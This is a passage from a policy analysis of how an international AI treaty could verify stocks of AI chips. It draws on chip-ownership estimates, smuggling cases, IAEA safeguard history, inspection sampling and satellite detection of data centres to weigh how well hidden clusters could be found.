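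In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use Epoch AI's data to report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. (They write "chips", but the total matches Epoch AI's figure in H100 equivalents.) Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to unnamed Chinese owners and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them small but known companies. They guess that further research would still leave about a million unaccounted for, and they treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

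That ceiling is only as accurate as the estimate of how many chips the world has made. The output of Chinese factories is especially uncertain. ChinaTalk's 90% interval for Chinese-made chips spans more than half a million H100e.

The census would probably record smuggled chips in the wrong place. Nvidia's records show who first bought each chip, such as a server company or a trader in Singapore. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database built mostly from sales figures, leaves smuggled chips out of China's total, so many of them presumably appear under "Other". An international body that started from Nvidia's records would look for the chips in Southeast Asia and find them missing. China's declaration would include them only if their current holders admitted having them.

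Some holders of restricted chips might declare them under an agreement. Selling these chips is not illegal within China, as Epoch AI notes, so Chinese owners may face little legal risk at home. Paying owners to hand in chips could help, and an amnesty from American prosecutors could too, since serial numbers could identify the people who supplied the chips. But the Chinese government might prefer to keep the chips secret, since a hidden reserve of 660,000 H100-equivalents could fill 66 clusters of 10,000.

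Chips made in China raise a different problem, because no foreign company sold them and the state making the declaration controls the factories' records. Even an honest foundry's records can misclassify chips, as TSMC's did when Huawei ordered through another company.

Memory sales may offer a useful check on declared chip stocks. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and Koopmanschap and Barten name only three producers: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the US. Their past sales to Chinese companies could put a rough upper limit on how many chips those companies had finished. The limit would be too low if the companies had bought memory through fronts or made their own.

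A long negotiation would give states time to hide chips. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to begin tracking large clusters before a treaty takes effect, and to have inspectors at every site above 10,000 H100e on the treaty's first day. Once factories were under reliable monitoring, no new chips could join the hidden stock. The chips already hidden would also age, since most AI chips are in use for only a few years.

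Better algorithms could offset this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. After three years at that pace, a hidden cluster could train a model that would once have required 27 times as many chips. This is one reason their draft would restrict AI research as well as hardware.

### The record of nuclear safeguards

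The International Atomic Energy Agency has been checking declared nuclear stocks for decades, and its record suggests that a state would cheat outside them. Baker found no case in which a state had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under the agency's comprehensive safeguards. States that wanted a secret weapons programme used undeclared facilities, which the agency repeatedly missed. A good chip register might similarly lead cheats to obtain unregistered chips instead of diverting registered ones.

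Baker looked at the four countries where the agency has investigated sites that proved to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had exceptional powers from the UN Security Council after the Gulf War. He found no country where the agency's routine procedures mainly prompted the investigation. He could count only violations that became known, so the true record could be worse.

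The agency did have the right to make special inspections, but it rarely used it. By custom, it first needed credible evidence of a violation. When Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria, no special inspection followed. Since the late 1990s, many states have accepted stronger rules, the Additional Protocols, which make it easier to visit suspicious places and allow inspections of declared sites at two hours' notice or less, instead of 24. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly expected to need about 100 people to prepare their replica servers for an inspection, which they could hardly have done in two hours.

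The number of visits needed looks manageable. The agency carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, roughly twice the number of BIS's end-use checks. Baker cites estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres worldwide, only some of which hold advanced AI chips.

Random sampling would work well against large diversions. Suppose the register listed 20 million chips and 10,000 of them were missing. Inspectors who asked to see about 4,600 randomly chosen chips would have a 90% chance of picking at least one missing chip. If only 16 were missing, they would need to ask for almost 3 million for the same chance.

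Inspections also require states to reveal where their data centres are. Baker points out that nearly all states have disclosed their civilian nuclear sites, and that the US and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapons were based.

New chip production would pose a diplomatic problem because TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan, which cannot easily join a treaty alongside China. Taiwan is also outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts International Atomic Energy Agency inspections through an agreement with the agency and the US. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for chips.

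### Chips compared with electronics and uranium

| | Ordinary electronics | AI chips | Nuclear material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | Many | A few designers and fewer than 20 factories | A limited number of mostly state-controlled plants |
| Identification | Often none for a single part | Serial number; a built-in key on many models | Numbered containers and seals; the contents have to be measured |
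| Amount that matters | A parcel | Hundreds to many thousands of chips | Tens of kilograms for a bomb |
| Signs during use | None | Heat and a large, steady power demand | Radiation, heat and specialised plants |
| Signs in storage | None | None | Radiation and microscopic particles |

AI chips are much easier to register than the cheap components that reached Russia's weapons makers, but harder to detect than uranium. An inspector with a radiation detector can tell that a sealed drum contains uranium, and a wipe from a wall can show that uranium was once in the room. An AI chip in a crate looks much like other computer hardware and leaves no trace when it is moved. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart expect lost or stolen chips to be difficult to find.

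A single GPU is easy to hide, but a useful number of them takes up much more room than the uranium for a bomb. 220,000 H100e of Nvidia's B200s would fill 11,000 eight-chip servers, about five times as many as the auditor counted in Company-1's three warehouses.

Large clusters can be detected once they are running. A site with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite images reliable above that size. It needs rows of cooling towers that would look odd beside an ordinary building of the same size. At 1,000 H100e, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits into a 12-metre container. A computer program that Koopmanschap and Barten cite recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images but missed all four of the smaller ones.

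*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly concludes that inspectors would very likely know about the large clusters, but that violators might run small secret ones. The limit of 10,000 H100e is based on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the limit applies only if nobody is trying to hide the building. If a state were trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. Newer chips also allow a smaller site to hold the same computing power, since 10,000 H100e is only about 4,000 B200s.

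### How far the smuggling record applies

Tracking chips would in several respects be easier under an agreement than the smuggling record suggests. China has no duty to help the US enforce its export rules, so dealers there can advertise smuggled servers openly. A party to the draft treaty would have to search its own territory, using its police and its companies' sales records. Any cluster above 16 H100e outside a declared site would be a violation in itself.

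Many of the diverted chips passed through countries where the buyer needed no licence, whereas the draft treaty would require approval for every transfer. The treaty would also remove much of the demand for smuggling, because it presumes that members may buy chips from one another. A Chinese company that wanted to run an existing model could buy its servers lawfully. The remaining customers for smuggled chips would be fewer but more worrying, because they would be the ones who wanted to avoid monitoring.

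Other differences make the smuggling record look too encouraging. Scher and Thiergart assume that a government might spend billions of dollars on evading an agreement. At the illustrative price of $40,000 per H100, a cluster of 10,000 would cost $400 million, less than the value of the servers that allegedly went to China in a few weeks in the Super Micro case. Unlike a broker, who has to find customers and use banks, a government can classify the whole project, connect the site to a military power supply and imprison anyone who talks.

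Inspectors could still check China's declaration of imported chips against the records of Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers, companies that China does not control. For these chips, an agreement with real inspection rights should do considerably better than export controls have.

We learn almost nothing from the smuggling cases about chips that a state makes for itself. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025. If the Chinese government had kept 5% of them off a register, about 40,000 chips would have gone undeclared without a border crossing or a payment through a foreign bank. This source may already be larger than smuggling. By the earlier estimates, China had about 904,000 H100e of its own chips at the end of 2025 and 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips.
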